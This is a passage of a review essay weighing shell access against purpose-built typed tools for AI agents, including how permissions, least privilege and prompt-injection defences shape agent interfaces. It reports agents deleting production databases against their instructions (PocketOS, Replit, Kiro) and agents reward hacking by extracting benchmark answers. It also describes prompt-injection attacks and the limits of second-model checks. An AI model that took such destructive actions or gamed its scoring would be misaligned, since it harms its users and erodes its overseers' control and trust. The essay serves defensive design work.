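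A better reply from defenders is that these experiments barely test their main claim. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined the source code of 13 coding agents, which had between 0 and 37 tools. But every agent that let the model direct its own work provided the same four abilities: reading, searching, editing and running code. A shell already provides all four, so adding or removing tools that duplicate it can change the convenience and cost of an action, but seldom whether the action is possible. The bitter lesson predicts the most harm where a catalogue lacks a tool that nobody foresaw a need for, as with Browser Use's missing upload function. That prediction is plausible, but SWE-agent and the two later studies neither confirm nor refute it, because they all left the shell in place.

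### Human-written code is human knowledge

The bitter lesson is also in some tension with the argument from familiarity. If models are good at bash because they have read a lot of code, their advantage comes from knowledge that people wrote down. Bash and the Chrome DevTools Protocol are also human designs. Zunic relies on both arguments, urging developers to remove human assumptions from the interface while explaining that models saw "millions of tokens" of the protocol's commands in training.

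In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton whether language models are an example of the bitter lesson. Sutton replied that they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case of an approach based on human knowledge losing. If he is right, an interface that suits today's models because of their training data may have only a temporary advantage.

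The best reply is close to one Patel offered in the interview, that human text gives a model a reasonable starting point for learning from experience. The terminal training described in the previous section does this to some extent. Sutton complains that language models have no goal and no way to find out whether they were right, but a model in a terminal gets a reward when its work passes a hidden test. He also says that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, but *ECHO* trains models to predict what a terminal will print. These examples weaken Sutton's criticism as it applies to agents.

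They don't fully answer it, because the training uses tasks that developers chose and stops before the model goes into use, whereas Sutton wants systems that keep learning from ordinary interaction. Sutton accepts that starting from human knowledge need not be a mistake, but says it has always turned out badly because people become locked into it. Patel thinks language models could still be the base for learning from interaction, and the interview didn't settle the matter.

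The reply weakens the case for bash in particular, because the more a model's skill comes from rewards, the less it matters that people have written so much bash. A consistent follower of Sutton might want agents to discover their own interfaces. *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026) describes a version of this, in which an interface is a program that can be revised like any other software. For a spreadsheet, such an interface might show the agent the relevant rows and formulas, accept many edits at once and return the changed values. Although this is a structured tool, it would be compatible with the bitter lesson if a general process of trial and improvement produced it.

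Defenders of shells can accept this too, since an agent needs somewhere to write and run such a program. Zunic's agent used its access to code to write the upload function it lacked. The part of the argument that still holds supports giving agents broad access, including the ability to build new tools, and bash is only one way to provide that.

### Abilities and permissions

Sutton's thesis is about making systems more capable. Limits on what an agent may do serve another purpose, and greater ability doesn't make them obsolete. The chess programs that did without human strategy still had to follow the rules of chess. Similarly, a shop might give its customer-service agent a `refund` tool that rejects amounts above $100. A better model may justify raising that limit if it exists because the model often gets amounts wrong, but not if it exists because only a manager may approve larger refunds.

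Writers who apply the bitter lesson to harnesses sometimes overlook this difference. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) lists the components that developers build around models, such as retry rules, methods for shortening the input and lists of permitted tools. It predicts that almost all of them will "dissolve into the next generation of models". That may well be right for retry rules. A list of permitted tools could also become unnecessary if it exists only to keep a weak model from getting confused, but it might also record what the agent is authorized to do.

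The defenders' best reply is that they want to move permissions rather than abolish them. Schmid would have the harness control access to files and networks and block destructive actions, while the model works through a shell. Zunic proposes to "start with maximal capability, then restrict". In Claude Code, according to the newsletter Latent Space, Anthropic gave the model bash and replaced human approval of every change with permission rules. Approving each edit made sense when models were unreliable. As models improved, Anthropic could relax that requirement and still control what the agent was allowed to do.

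This reply answers the objection in principle, but it makes the order of work important. Zunic suggests adding restrictions informally, based on test results, and also says in the same essay that models "don't need your guardrails". Tests are good at revealing common failures but much less likely to reveal a rare action that the agent had no authority to take, especially if nobody thought to test for it.

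Starting with full access also changes what the developer has to foresee. A developer who writes a catalogue has to anticipate every action the agent will need, and forgetting one leaves a task unfinished. If the developer instead starts with an unrestricted shell and then forbids particular actions, the list has to cover everything the agent must not do, and the shop could lose $4,000 because of one omission.

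## The case for purpose-built tools

Advocates of purpose-built tools argue that, besides allowing control over permissions, these tools may help an agent get more done or work more cheaply. A shell command returns whatever the program prints, and most programs' output is written for people, who can skim. A purpose-built tool can return only what the model needs and handle steps that models tend to get wrong.

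Developers of coding agents have often acted on this idea for file editing. SWE-agent's custom commands were an early example, and Rombaut found that several agents built independently, including OpenHands and OpenCode, have much the same editing tool. The model quotes the text to be replaced and supplies the new text, and the tool makes the change. According to Rombaut, the agents share this design because models use it more reliably than line numbers or unified diffs, a standard format for describing changes to files. Diffs are common in public code projects, so if familiarity were all that mattered, these agents should have used diffs instead.

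### Editing code by name

String replacement also has a weakness, because the quoted text must match the file exactly and occur only once. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested the format on 97 edits, deriving each request from the known correct answer to rule out model mistakes. Eleven still failed, all because the quoted text appeared more than once.

Kim, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *CODESTRUCT*, a study from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, let the agent name the thing it wants to change. Their tools turn a file into a syntax tree, a nested outline in which the file contains classes, classes contain functions and functions contain statements. Suppose the shop's refund code is a function called `refund` inside a class called `Order`. The agent could read it and then replace it like this:

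```text
readCode orders.py --selector Order.refund
editCode orders.py replace_node Order.refund --replacement '...'
```

For a folder, `readCode` lists the files. For a short file, it returns the whole text, and for a long one (say, over about 10,000 characters), it returns only the names and arguments of the classes and functions. If the request also includes the name of a function or class, it returns the full code for that function or class. The name can be approximate, so `guf` finds `get_user_file`.

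`editCode` finds the named part in the tree, or returns an error if it isn't there. It adjusts the indentation of the new code to fit, then inserts, replaces or removes the part. Before saving, it checks the syntax of the result and rejects the edit if it would break the file.

Kim and colleagues added these tools to SWE-agent and tested six models on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, without training any of them on the new tools:

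| Model | Problems solved, before → after | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0% → 67.2% | −19.1% | −45.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.4% → 62.0% | −31.9% | −72.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 19.6% → 40.4% | +40.8% | +10.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder (480 billion parameters) | 61.2% → 66.2% | −12.5% | +44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.8% → 16.0% | −17.5% | −16.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% → 13.0% | −38.3% | −27.3% |

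GPT-5 solved six more of the 500 problems with the new tools, which could easily be chance, and Qwen3-8B solved one fewer. The token savings are more convincing. In one example, an agent with the ordinary tools took 21 steps to find the right function and 54 to finish the repair, while the agent with the new tools took two steps to find it and 24 to finish.

GPT-5-nano is the odd case. It left the code unchanged in 233 of its 500 attempts with the ordinary tools, but in only 36 with the new ones. It also made 20% more failed edits with the new tools. It seems to have become better at finding where to edit but had trouble writing the unfamiliar commands, and it used more tokens because it kept trying instead of stopping.

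On a second benchmark, CodeAssistBench, all six models improved by 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points. But the benchmark has only 135 tasks, and for four of the models the gain was a single task.

It is less clear why the tools helped. Kim and colleagues blame brittle text matching, and failed edits did fall by 76% to 88% for the three most capable models. But they also report that the logs contained no messages about duplicate or missing text. Reading may have mattered more than editing. GPT-5-mini lost 5.2 points when they removed `readCode` and 1.4 when they removed `editCode`, although losing `editCode` raised its costs by 39%. Qwen3-32B solved 8.2% of the problems without `readCode`, compared with 14.8% with neither tool. Kim and colleagues suggest that the remaining tools no longer fitted together.

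The study compared one set of purpose-built tools with another, so it doesn't show that a designed interface beats a shell. Its baseline had a string-replacement editor and a map of each project's files as well as bash. Newer models have solved more than 96% of the same benchmark with bash alone, which leaves few failures for a better editor to prevent.

The more capable models made far fewer errors with two tools they had not practised than with a kind of editor that many agents use. This counts against the claim that custom tools work against what models know. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026), which trained models on different edit formats, also found that formats that replaced whole blocks or functions gave more accurate results than one that worked line by line.

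### Where text search does better

Tools that analyze code structure can greatly reduce how much an agent has to read. *Codebase-Memory* (2026), which lets agents query a stored map of a program's structure, reports a tenfold reduction in token use at "competitive quality", which may still be lower quality.

Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, found less favourable results. A language server is a program that code editors use to look up where each name is defined and used. Xu gave Claude models either a language server or `grep`, the standard Unix program for searching text. When the task was to find the file responsible for a bug, Claude Opus 4.8 always succeeded with either tool but used 6% more tokens with the language server. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 118% more. Only the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, used fewer tokens with the language server, saving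 26%.

Opus was more accurate with the language server than with `grep` when finding every place that calls a given function. About a quarter of the places it listed using `grep` were wrong, compared with none using the language server. It missed about a third of the real ones with either tool. The language server's advantage was largest for names that also appeared in comments, tests or unrelated code, and disappeared for distinctive names.

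Xu then asked Opus to rename six functions that were used in several files. Opus always succeeded with `grep`, but with the language server it succeeded 67% of the time, or 83% when the tool also returned the surrounding lines. One of the remaining failures was due to a comment that mentioned the old name. A language server ignores comments because they aren't part of the running program, which makes sense for tracing calls but not for renaming. The designer of a tool has to decide what is relevant, while text search leaves that decision to the model. The percentages are rough because Xu tested only six renames, with a few attempts at each, but the comment problem would occur at any scale.

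Purpose-built tools can also lead a model to split its work into pieces that are too small. In the study by Fan and colleagues, the largest Nemotron model made 4.6 repeat edits to files per SWE-bench task when it had file tools, and 1.5 with bash alone. Its largest edit was typically 18 lines with the tools and 54 without them.

### Bash against a database

Braintrust, which makes software for evaluating AI systems, worked with the cloud company Vercel on the most direct test of the shell outside programming. In *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, Goyal (2026) asked agents questions about a collection of issues and proposed code changes from GitHub. Some questions were simple, such as how many open issues mention security. Others required connecting records, such as finding bugs that one person reported and another later claimed to have fixed.

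Goyal ran three agents on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first could query a database in SQL. The second had the same data as JSON files and explored them with just-bash, Vercel's shell tool. The third could only search and read the files.

| Agent | Accuracy | Average tokens | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 100% | 155,531 | $0.51 | 45 seconds |
| Bash | 52.7% | 1,062,031 | $3.34 | 401 seconds |
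| File search and reading | 63.0% | 1,275,871 | $3.89 | 126 seconds |

The bash agent failed even though it wrote elaborate chains of `find`, `grep`, `jq` and other programs. Goyal concluded that the model knew shell scripting very well but that this knowledge "didn't translate to better task performance". This is probably the hardest result in the debate to reconcile with the familiarity view.

However, the test had faults, several of which hurt bash. Commands that should have taken milliseconds hit a 10-second limit because just-bash was checking 68,000 files one by one. Nobody had told the bash agent how the JSON files were organised. Goyal also found an error in how the data had been loaded. Five questions had wrong or ambiguous expected answers, and the bash agent sometimes lost marks for finding valid results missing from the answer key. The SQL agent's perfect score looks a little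 odd, since it must have matched the faulty answers too.

Describing the files to the bash agent helped, but not enough to close the gap. Goyal says the gap "narrowed significantly" after all the repairs but gives no new accuracy figure for bash. The 52.7% therefore underestimates what bash can do on this task, and it's hard to say by how much.

Goyal then gave one agent both bash and the database. It tended to answer a question in SQL and then check the result by searching the files. It consistently scored 100%, while the SQL agent now occasionally made mistakes. The checking took about twice as many tokens as SQL alone.

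This is a weak argument for narrow typed tools, because SQL is a decades-old general language and the SQL agent could write any query. Its data was already in tables made for counting and matching, whereas the bash agent had to rebuild the connections between records from thousands of files. SQL and bash also work well together. Vercel's *Introducing bash-tool for filesystem-based context retrieval* describes an agent that turns questions into SQL, using bash commands first to find the information it needs. Vercel says a redesign of that agent reduced its token use and made its answers more accurate.

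### Actions that belong to the harness

A different argument for purpose-built tools is that a shell can't do certain things, however good the model is. Ronacher observed in October 2026 that bash "can only compose programs that run", and some of an agent's actions are not programs.

Looking at a picture is the simplest example. If an agent runs `cat photo.png`, the shell returns the file's raw bytes as meaningless text. For the model to see the picture, the harness has to put the image into the next request in the format the model's server expects. Even Schmid's stripped-down harness kept an image viewer alongside bash. Starting a sub-agent, a second model that works on part of the task, also depends on the harness, which runs the agent's loop and has to start another one.

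A developer could write a shell command that sends the harness a request to do these things. Ronacher considers this possible but crude. If the shell runs in a sandbox, the command would also need a way to reach the harness from inside the sandbox.

Ronacher's own solution is Codemode, a form of programmatic tool calling in the coding agent Pi, whose developers refused to support MCP until September 2026. Codemode programs run on the same side as the harness, and bash is one of the tools they can call. In one session the model wrote a program that used bash to fetch 100 GitHub issues, then used a separate model to classify how frustrated each author was. Claude Code has an experimental version of the same idea, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Adds Experimental Code Mode to Orchestrate Tool Calls with JavaScript* (2026). In both, a program can combine the shell with other tools.

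### Purpose-built tools as shell commands

Defenders of the shell have a good reply to most of this. A shell can run a database client or a syntax-aware editor, so a purpose-built tool can be a command instead of a schema. *CODESTRUCT* comes close to this. Kim and colleagues provide their tools through MCP, but their sample transcript shows the agent using them as command lines, in the form given above. Goyal's combined agent also closely resembles a shell with a database client installed.

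Ronacher argued in 2025 that an agent working on GitHub uses its input far more efficiently with `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, than with GitHub's MCP server. Mak and colleagues found no detectable gain from adding typed tools to bash in office work.

But making this reply means accepting that design matters and arguing instead about how to package the tool. Someone still has to build `editCode`, and a new tool is equally unfamiliar to the model in either form.

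Packaging also changes what a tool can guarantee. `editCode` never saves a file with broken syntax, but an agent with a shell can change the same file with `sed`, which doesn't check syntax. Edits would be guaranteed to leave valid syntax only if the agent had no other way to write files. *CODESTRUCT* doesn't provide that guarantee because its agents kept their shell.

Agents can chain commands together, but this supposed advantage may not be unique to commands. *You Said No MCP!* (2026), by Earendil, the company behind Pi, says there is no fundamental reason why agents couldn't combine MCP tools the same way, provided the tools return structured data. For images and sub-agents, a command could only pass a request to the harness, which would still need its own tool to carry it out.

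These studies don't settle whether a model works better with an operation offered as a shell command or as a typed tool. Kim and colleagues compared different operations, and Goyal compared different ways of storing data. Settling the question would require giving the same model the same operation in both forms, which neither study did.

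## The argument that safety requirements should decide the interface

People who hold the safety view would not wait for that experiment before choosing an interface. They first ask what the agent must be unable to do, then choose an interface that makes those actions impossible, and only then consider how easily the model can use it. If the model does worse with that interface, the developer can accept the loss in exchange for control or try to eliminate it through training.

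For the online shop, the safety requirements might rule out refunds above $100 without a manager's approval and any access to another customer's orders. A shell on a machine that holds the payment key allows both, however good the model is. An instruction in the prompt isn't enough, because these limits have to hold even if the model misunderstands its task or an attacker tricks it.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

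This reasoning is decades older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, lists eight design principles for shared computers, and the safety view rests mainly on two of them. Least privilege limits every program and user to the privileges the job requires. Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized.

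Least privilege is partly a precaution against accidents, because it limits the damage an error can do. It also leaves fewer programs to audit if somebody misuses a privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline where a reservation agent (here a person) can make and cancel bookings, while a boarding agent can also print the list of passengers on a flight. The airline might withhold that list from reservation agents so that a request from the police goes to the right level of management. Like the shop's rule that only a manager may approve larger refunds, the limit reflects whose decision it is, not suspicion of the agents.

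Complete mediation is harder to achieve, because one unchecked route is enough to defeat it, as `sed` does for the syntax check in `editCode`.

A third principle, fail-safe defaults, favours a list of permitted actions over a list of forbidden ones, partly because someone will soon complain about a missing permission, while a missing prohibition may go unnoticed.

The 1975 paper also describes something close to a catalogue: a protected subsystem, whose data other programs can reach only by calling particular procedures at designated entry points. A payment service that the agent can reach only through `refund` works like this. But a shell command could be an entry point too, if the shell had no other way to reach the payment service. The principles call for a small number of checked routes, but don't specify what notation the agent should use. Saltzer and Schroeder also say that the principles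 work best as warnings, not absolute rules.

### Agents that read untrusted text

A language model may follow instructions in any text it reads, which is a problem most ordinary programs don't have. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, a file or an email, and the model acts on them. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can give reliable guarantees against such attacks. They propose restricting agents so that untrusted text, once read, cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects.

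The simplest of the six designs is the action selector. The model reads a request and chooses from a list of predefined actions, perhaps filling in a template. The results never go back to the model. If a customer of the shop asks where order 1042 is, the model selects the delivery lookup, and ordinary software sends the customer the answer. Instructions that an attacker has written into a delivery note cannot influence the model, because it never reads the note.

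This protection depends on both the fixed list of actions and withholding the results from the agent. An ordinary agent with a catalogue reads its tools' results, so an attacker can still trick it into misusing a permitted tool. Another of the designs, in which the agent commits to a plan before it reads anything untrusted, has a similar gap. If the plan is to read today's calendar and email it to the user's boss, a malicious calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents.

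Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare several designs for an assistant that finds and organises a user's files, on the assumption that an attacker controls some of the files:

| Design | Usefulness | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Full shell | Could in principle do every task, but might delete many files by accident | Any file the model reads could make it run arbitrary code |
| Shell, with the user approving each command | Cumbersome, and many users can't judge the commands | An attacker can disguise a harmful command |
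| Action selector | Loses most of the model's ability to search by meaning | Immune to instructions in files |
| Plan fixed in advance | Difficult if a later step depends on an earlier result | An attacker could use harmless-looking commands to copy private files to a public drive |
| A separate model for each file, which can give only fixed answers | Works only if the task can be split up this way | A malicious file affects only what happens to that file |

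These are the researchers' judgements about each design, and they report no success rates. The first row is still useful because it includes a danger that exists even without an attacker. A shell gives the model a very large number of actions, some of which would be disastrous mistakes.

### What a typed call gives the harness

The shop's developers could attach a rule to every tool in the catalogue:

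| Tool | Rule | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order(order_id)` | This customer's orders only | Changes nothing |
| `change_address(order_id, address)` | Only before the parcel leaves | Yes |
| `refund(order_id, amount)` | Above $100, a manager must approve | No |

The harness rejects a call to any tool outside this finite list. If the tool is on the list, the harness checks the arguments, as it did for the broken lamp, and applies the tool's own rule. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend similar checks for a furniture shop's chatbot, which a customer might persuade to return somebody else's order. The shop can prevent this by asking for the customer's credentials or by blocking access to other customers' data for the whole session, neither of which relies on the model's judgement.

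The last column determines when the harness asks a person for confirmation. Anthropic says reversibility is often a good criterion for choosing which actions should have a dedicated tool, because the harness can then require confirmation for those that are hard to reverse. This also reduces the number of requests. If the harness asked about every shell command, reviewers would see many harmless ones, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions.

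Finally, the harness can write a readable log. An auditor can see what happened from an entry with the tool's name, the order number and the amount, and Anthropic notes that developers can also trace and replay such calls. A shell log entry might be `python fix.py`, which is of little use unless somebody kept the file.

Some advantages of dedicated tools have little to do with security. According to *Agent Design Patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents on Claude, a harness can run several read-only tools at once if their developer has marked them as safe to run in parallel. It has to run bash commands one at a time because it can't distinguish a harmless `grep` from a `git push`, which publishes code. A dedicated editing tool can also block an overwrite if the file has changed since the model last read it.

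But an action with a declared type can still do harm. The 60 typed tools that Mak and colleagues built for their simulated company include one that deletes files and one that deletes whole projects. The harness can recognise such a call immediately, but somebody still has to decide when to allow it.

### Starting with bash

Unlike the pure safety view, the rule of thumb in Anthropic's *Agent Design Patterns* starts with bash for breadth. It then adds a dedicated tool for any action that the harness needs to control, display, log or run in parallel. In its example, a harness can easily require approval for a `send_email` tool, but not for a `curl` command that has the same effect.

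Creating the tool doesn't stop the agent from taking the same action through the shell. If the agent still has bash, network access and the email password, it can send the message with `curl` and skip the approval. Developers who follow Anthropic's order therefore have to restrict the shell each time they move an action out of it.

Anthropic also wants developers to keep re-evaluating which actions need their own tools. Its example is Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second Claude model reads each bash command and checks whether it is safe. Anthropic says this can reduce the need for dedicated tools, but recommends it only for tasks where users trust the general direction, and still sees a place for dedicated tools for some high-stakes actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are more sceptical of checks by a second model. Such checks make an attack harder, since the attacker has to get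 past both models, but they can't guarantee that it fails.

### Fluency is not evidence of safety

The familiarity view relies on how well models write commands, which is good evidence that they can finish tasks with a shell but very little evidence about whether a shell is safe. A model that can write an `rm -r` command to delete an old backup can write one to delete anything else. Both commands are correct bash, and only the folder name differs. The Tom's Hardware headline *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes such a case, in which the model mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup.

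Fluency can even increase the risk, because a fluent model's destructive command runs the first time, whereas a less fluent model's may fail with a syntax error.

Training in terminals won't necessarily correct this. In the `report.csv` task, for example, an agent that got the totals right but deleted an unrelated folder would score as well as one that left the folder alone. The folder would be in a temporary container, so nobody would lose anything. Developers could check for such damage, but a high score on a test without those checks isn't evidence that the model is careful.

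Better models make fewer mistakes and have learned a lot about what commands do, which should reduce accidents. But whether an action is acceptable often depends on facts about the organisation that training on bash code doesn't teach, such as which database holds the customers' bookings or who may approve a refund. Anthropic says that Claude "doesn't necessarily know" where an application's security boundary lies.

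### Shortcuts through the shell

The Microsoft study provides some direct evidence that a shell lets agents act in ways developers didn't intend. While preparing their experiments, Mak and colleagues observed reward hacking, or getting a good score without doing the intended work. Some agents found the benchmark's scoring scripts in its public code repository and extracted the answers. The benchmark simulates a software company, where an agent might have to get information from a coworker played by another model. Other agents read the files that defined these coworkers instead of contacting them.

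Mak and colleagues report this behaviour in the interfaces that included a shell. The catalogue had tools for messaging coworkers and using the company's own services, but none for downloading files from an arbitrary website. An agent with only those tools might have been just as willing to cheat, but it couldn't reach the repository. On the safety view, the purpose of a catalogue is to prevent such behaviour without anyone having to know what the model is inclined to do. In a real company, an agent that behaved this way might read a colleague's private files instead of asking a question.

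Mak and colleagues mention the cheating only in a brief note about the development phase and don't say how often it happened, so the risk can't be estimated from their report. They also dealt with the problem without removing the shell, by blocking access to the repository and encrypting the information about the coworkers. In the final runs, agents with only bash still scored over 20 points higher than agents with only typed tools. However, the researchers had to discover the shortcuts before they could close them, which wasn't necessary with the catalogue.

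Their recommendation agrees with much of the safety view. Although bash got better results, they suggest it only where a company can isolate the code that the agent runs. Where security or compliance rules restrict the agent to approved actions, they recommend programmatic tool calling. A company following this advice would therefore rule out interfaces that don't meet its security requirements before comparing the rest on performance.

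### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS handles reservations and payments for car-rental firms, some of which can't operate without it, according to its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

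Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where a company tests changes before they affect customers. When it had a problem with its credentials, it decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live database. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless somebody explicitly asked for them.

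Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and used `curl` to send Railway a `volumeDelete` request with the volume's identifier. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, although its web dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. Railway later recovered all the data.

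Giving the agent only a set of tools for the staging environment would almost certainly have prevented this, because the agent couldn't have searched the machine for a token or sent its own request to Railway. But a coding agent normally has to run code, and any program that could read the token and reach the network could have done the same damage.

Giving the agent better tools alongside its shell would not have been enough. Railway already had safer routes, and Abdelwahab says the agent bypassed them by directly calling an old endpoint, an address that accepts requests from programs. This is a failure of complete mediation because the safeguards left one way to delete a volume unprotected.

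The request was already typed. It used GraphQL, a language in which a service declares its operations and the types of their arguments, so `volumeDelete` was a named operation with a declared argument, much like a typed tool. Railway's server checked the token and carried out the request. It had no rule that treated production volumes differently and, on this route, no delay for actions that were hard to reverse. A catalogue with a typed but unrestricted `delete_volume` tool would have failed in the same way.

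Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server and argues that its predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because an agent could still do harm if the tools allow it or if the agent can access Railway another way. Railway's own agent better illustrates the safety argument, because it holds every destructive operation for the user to review.

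Railway mainly changed its service, which now delays deletions through the programming interface by 48 hours, whoever requests them. The delay protects against an agent with a shell as well as one with typed tools. A token with narrower access would also have stopped this deletion. In a similar incident in 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted data from a production database. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit was automatically separating development databases from production ones and working on a planning-only mode. That mode comes closer to the safety view because the agent can't change anything while using it.

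The Standard describes a 13-hour interruption to one of Amazon's cloud systems after engineers let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes and the agent chose to delete and recreate an environment. Amazon denied that the incident was about AI at all and blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. Saltzer and Schroeder might well have agreed, since somebody had given a program more privileges than its job required. But if access controls were the problem, a developer could fix them without replacing the shell. Such incidents are good evidence for deciding in advance what an agent must be unable to do, but weaker evidence that the agent's interface has to impose the limit.

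### When a catalogue gets in the way

A common objection is that a strict catalogue won't protect much in practice. If it blocks too much real work, the agent will go around it or its owners will abandon it.

Agents do bypass dedicated tools if they can. In *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash*, Schmid observes that coding agents have started to use bash to read, edit and search files even though they have tools for those jobs, perhaps because the tools are no longer good enough for them. On the safety view, the solution is again to remove the shell or cut it off from whatever the tools protect.

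The objection about people is harder to answer. A developer whose agent keeps getting stuck may add a tool that runs any database query, or give the agent a token with full access. Abdelwahab says that Railway's process made the broadest tokens the easiest to create, and that PocketOS ended up with more access than the work required, which happened without an attacker or a clever model.

Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this difficulty in their eighth principle, psychological acceptability, which requires protection to be easy enough to use that people apply it routinely and correctly. They were writing about human users, who include the developers using an agent's interface. Their principle somewhat weakens the idea that ease of use only detracts from safety. If a model performs poorly with a safe interface, its owner also has a reason to replace that interface with an unsafe one, so part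 of the loss in convenience eventually becomes a loss in safety.

How serious this is depends on the job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the action selector to only two of their ten case studies, the file assistant and the customer-service chatbot. For the file assistant, they say it gives up most of what makes a language model useful. It suits the chatbot much better, because customers mostly want the same few things. The chatbot will sometimes refuse a reasonable request its developers didn't think of, but the shop can pass that customer to an employee and add a tool if the request keeps coming up.

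A programmer's agent is a much worse fit. It has to run programs that didn't exist when the catalogue was written, so a useful catalogue would need a tool that runs arbitrary code, which would bring most of the shell's dangers with it. For software engineering, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest using two models instead of an action selector. One plans and uses the tools, and the other, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. The first model can still have broad powers, but what it reads is restricted.

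## Whether familiarity or breadth of access explains the shell's advantage

On the safety view, developers should accept a weaker agent if a safe interface requires it. How much weaker the agent would be depends on whether shells help agents because of their notation or because of the breadth of access they give. Only the notation is directly relevant to the familiarity view.

If familiar notation explains the advantage, the shop's agent should improve when it writes Python programs that call its typed tools, even though those tools still limit what it can do. If breadth of access explains it, that change should help little, and the agent should improve when it gets wider access, even through a JSON tool. Researchers have tried both changes, but not in the same study.

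### Python with the same tools

The Microsoft study by Mak and colleagues tested the first change. It gave the agent one of five interfaces and kept the model, task descriptions, basic prompt and stopping rules the same. Some tasks came from TheAgentCompany, the simulated software company, where an agent might have to compare job applicants' CVs in one online service with the hiring requirements in another. The others came from APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, such as reviewing a contract or valuing a company in a spreadsheet. The scores give partial credit for unfinished work.

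| Interface | TheAgentCompany: Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany: GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents: Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Programmatic tool calling | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Bash | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| Bash and typed tools | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |
| Bash and a folder for its own tools | 67.1% | 66.4% | 46.9% | 45.9% |

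Averaged over both models, with every task counting equally, bash beat typed tools by 24.6 points on TheAgentCompany and 6.2 on APEX-Agents. Programmatic tool calling beat typed tools by only 3.5 points on TheAgentCompany, a gain that came entirely from Opus 4.8, and trailed them by 1.5 on APEX-Agents, which could be chance. Switching to Python therefore helped the agents little when their programs could call only the catalogued tools. Bash beat programmatic tool calling by 21.2 points on TheAgentCompany and 7.7 on APEX-Agents.

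On APEX-Agents, the agents with bash and the agents with programmatic tool calling often wrote in the same language. The typical bash command was 12 lines long, and about two thirds of the commands contained a loop or a condition, usually inside a program that bash only started. Most of these programs were in Python. The two groups of agents differed mainly in what their programs could access.

The size of bash's lead also depends on the quality of the catalogue. The 60 tools that Mak and colleagues wrote for TheAgentCompany cover the services the tasks involve, but not everything an agent could do with those services from a shell. For example, they include tools for writing Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, but agents with a shell also wrote a script, `make_odt.py`, apparently to produce OpenDocument files. A better catalogue might have narrowed the gap. The gap was much smaller on APEX-Agents,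 which came with its own 20 typed tools, but the work was also different. Mak and colleagues suggest that a shell helps more with programming and moving between applications than with professional reasoning. The shell made the biggest difference in software engineering and the smallest in corporate law.

A more serious problem for the comparison is that the generated programs often failed. On TheAgentCompany, only 65.2% of them ran successfully, compared with 93.3% of direct calls to typed tools and 92.1% of bash commands. On APEX-Agents, the figures were 86.2% for programs, 90.9% for direct calls and 91.1% for bash commands. This is partly because one bad step can stop a whole program, while a direct call fails on its own. The failures show that a model can know Python very well and still write programs that fail. They also mean that the scores for programmatic tool calling may understate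 what a model could do by writing Python with this catalogue.

### Programs that use results they haven't seen

One reason programs fail is that the model has to write them before it sees any results. Suppose the shop's agent wants to refund the full price of an order:

```python
order = get_order(order_id=1042)
refund(order_id=1042, amount=order["total"])
```

This works only if `get_order` returns named values, including one called `total`. If the tool returns a list, or labels the price `amount`, the program stops with an error. An agent making JSON calls doesn't have this problem, because it reads the order before it writes the refund call.

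*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) compared agents that called tools through JSON with agents that wrote scripts. Rai built 12 mock services with a total of 42 tools and gave three open-weight models 119 tasks, such as following a chain of lookups or adding up invoices. With JSON, the agent received descriptions of all 42 tools. With scripts, it searched for the tools it wanted and then wrote a program. Rai tested scripts both with a description of what each tool returned and with the agent knowing only that the result would be a dictionary or a list.

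| Model | JSON calls | Scripts, results described | Scripts, results not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

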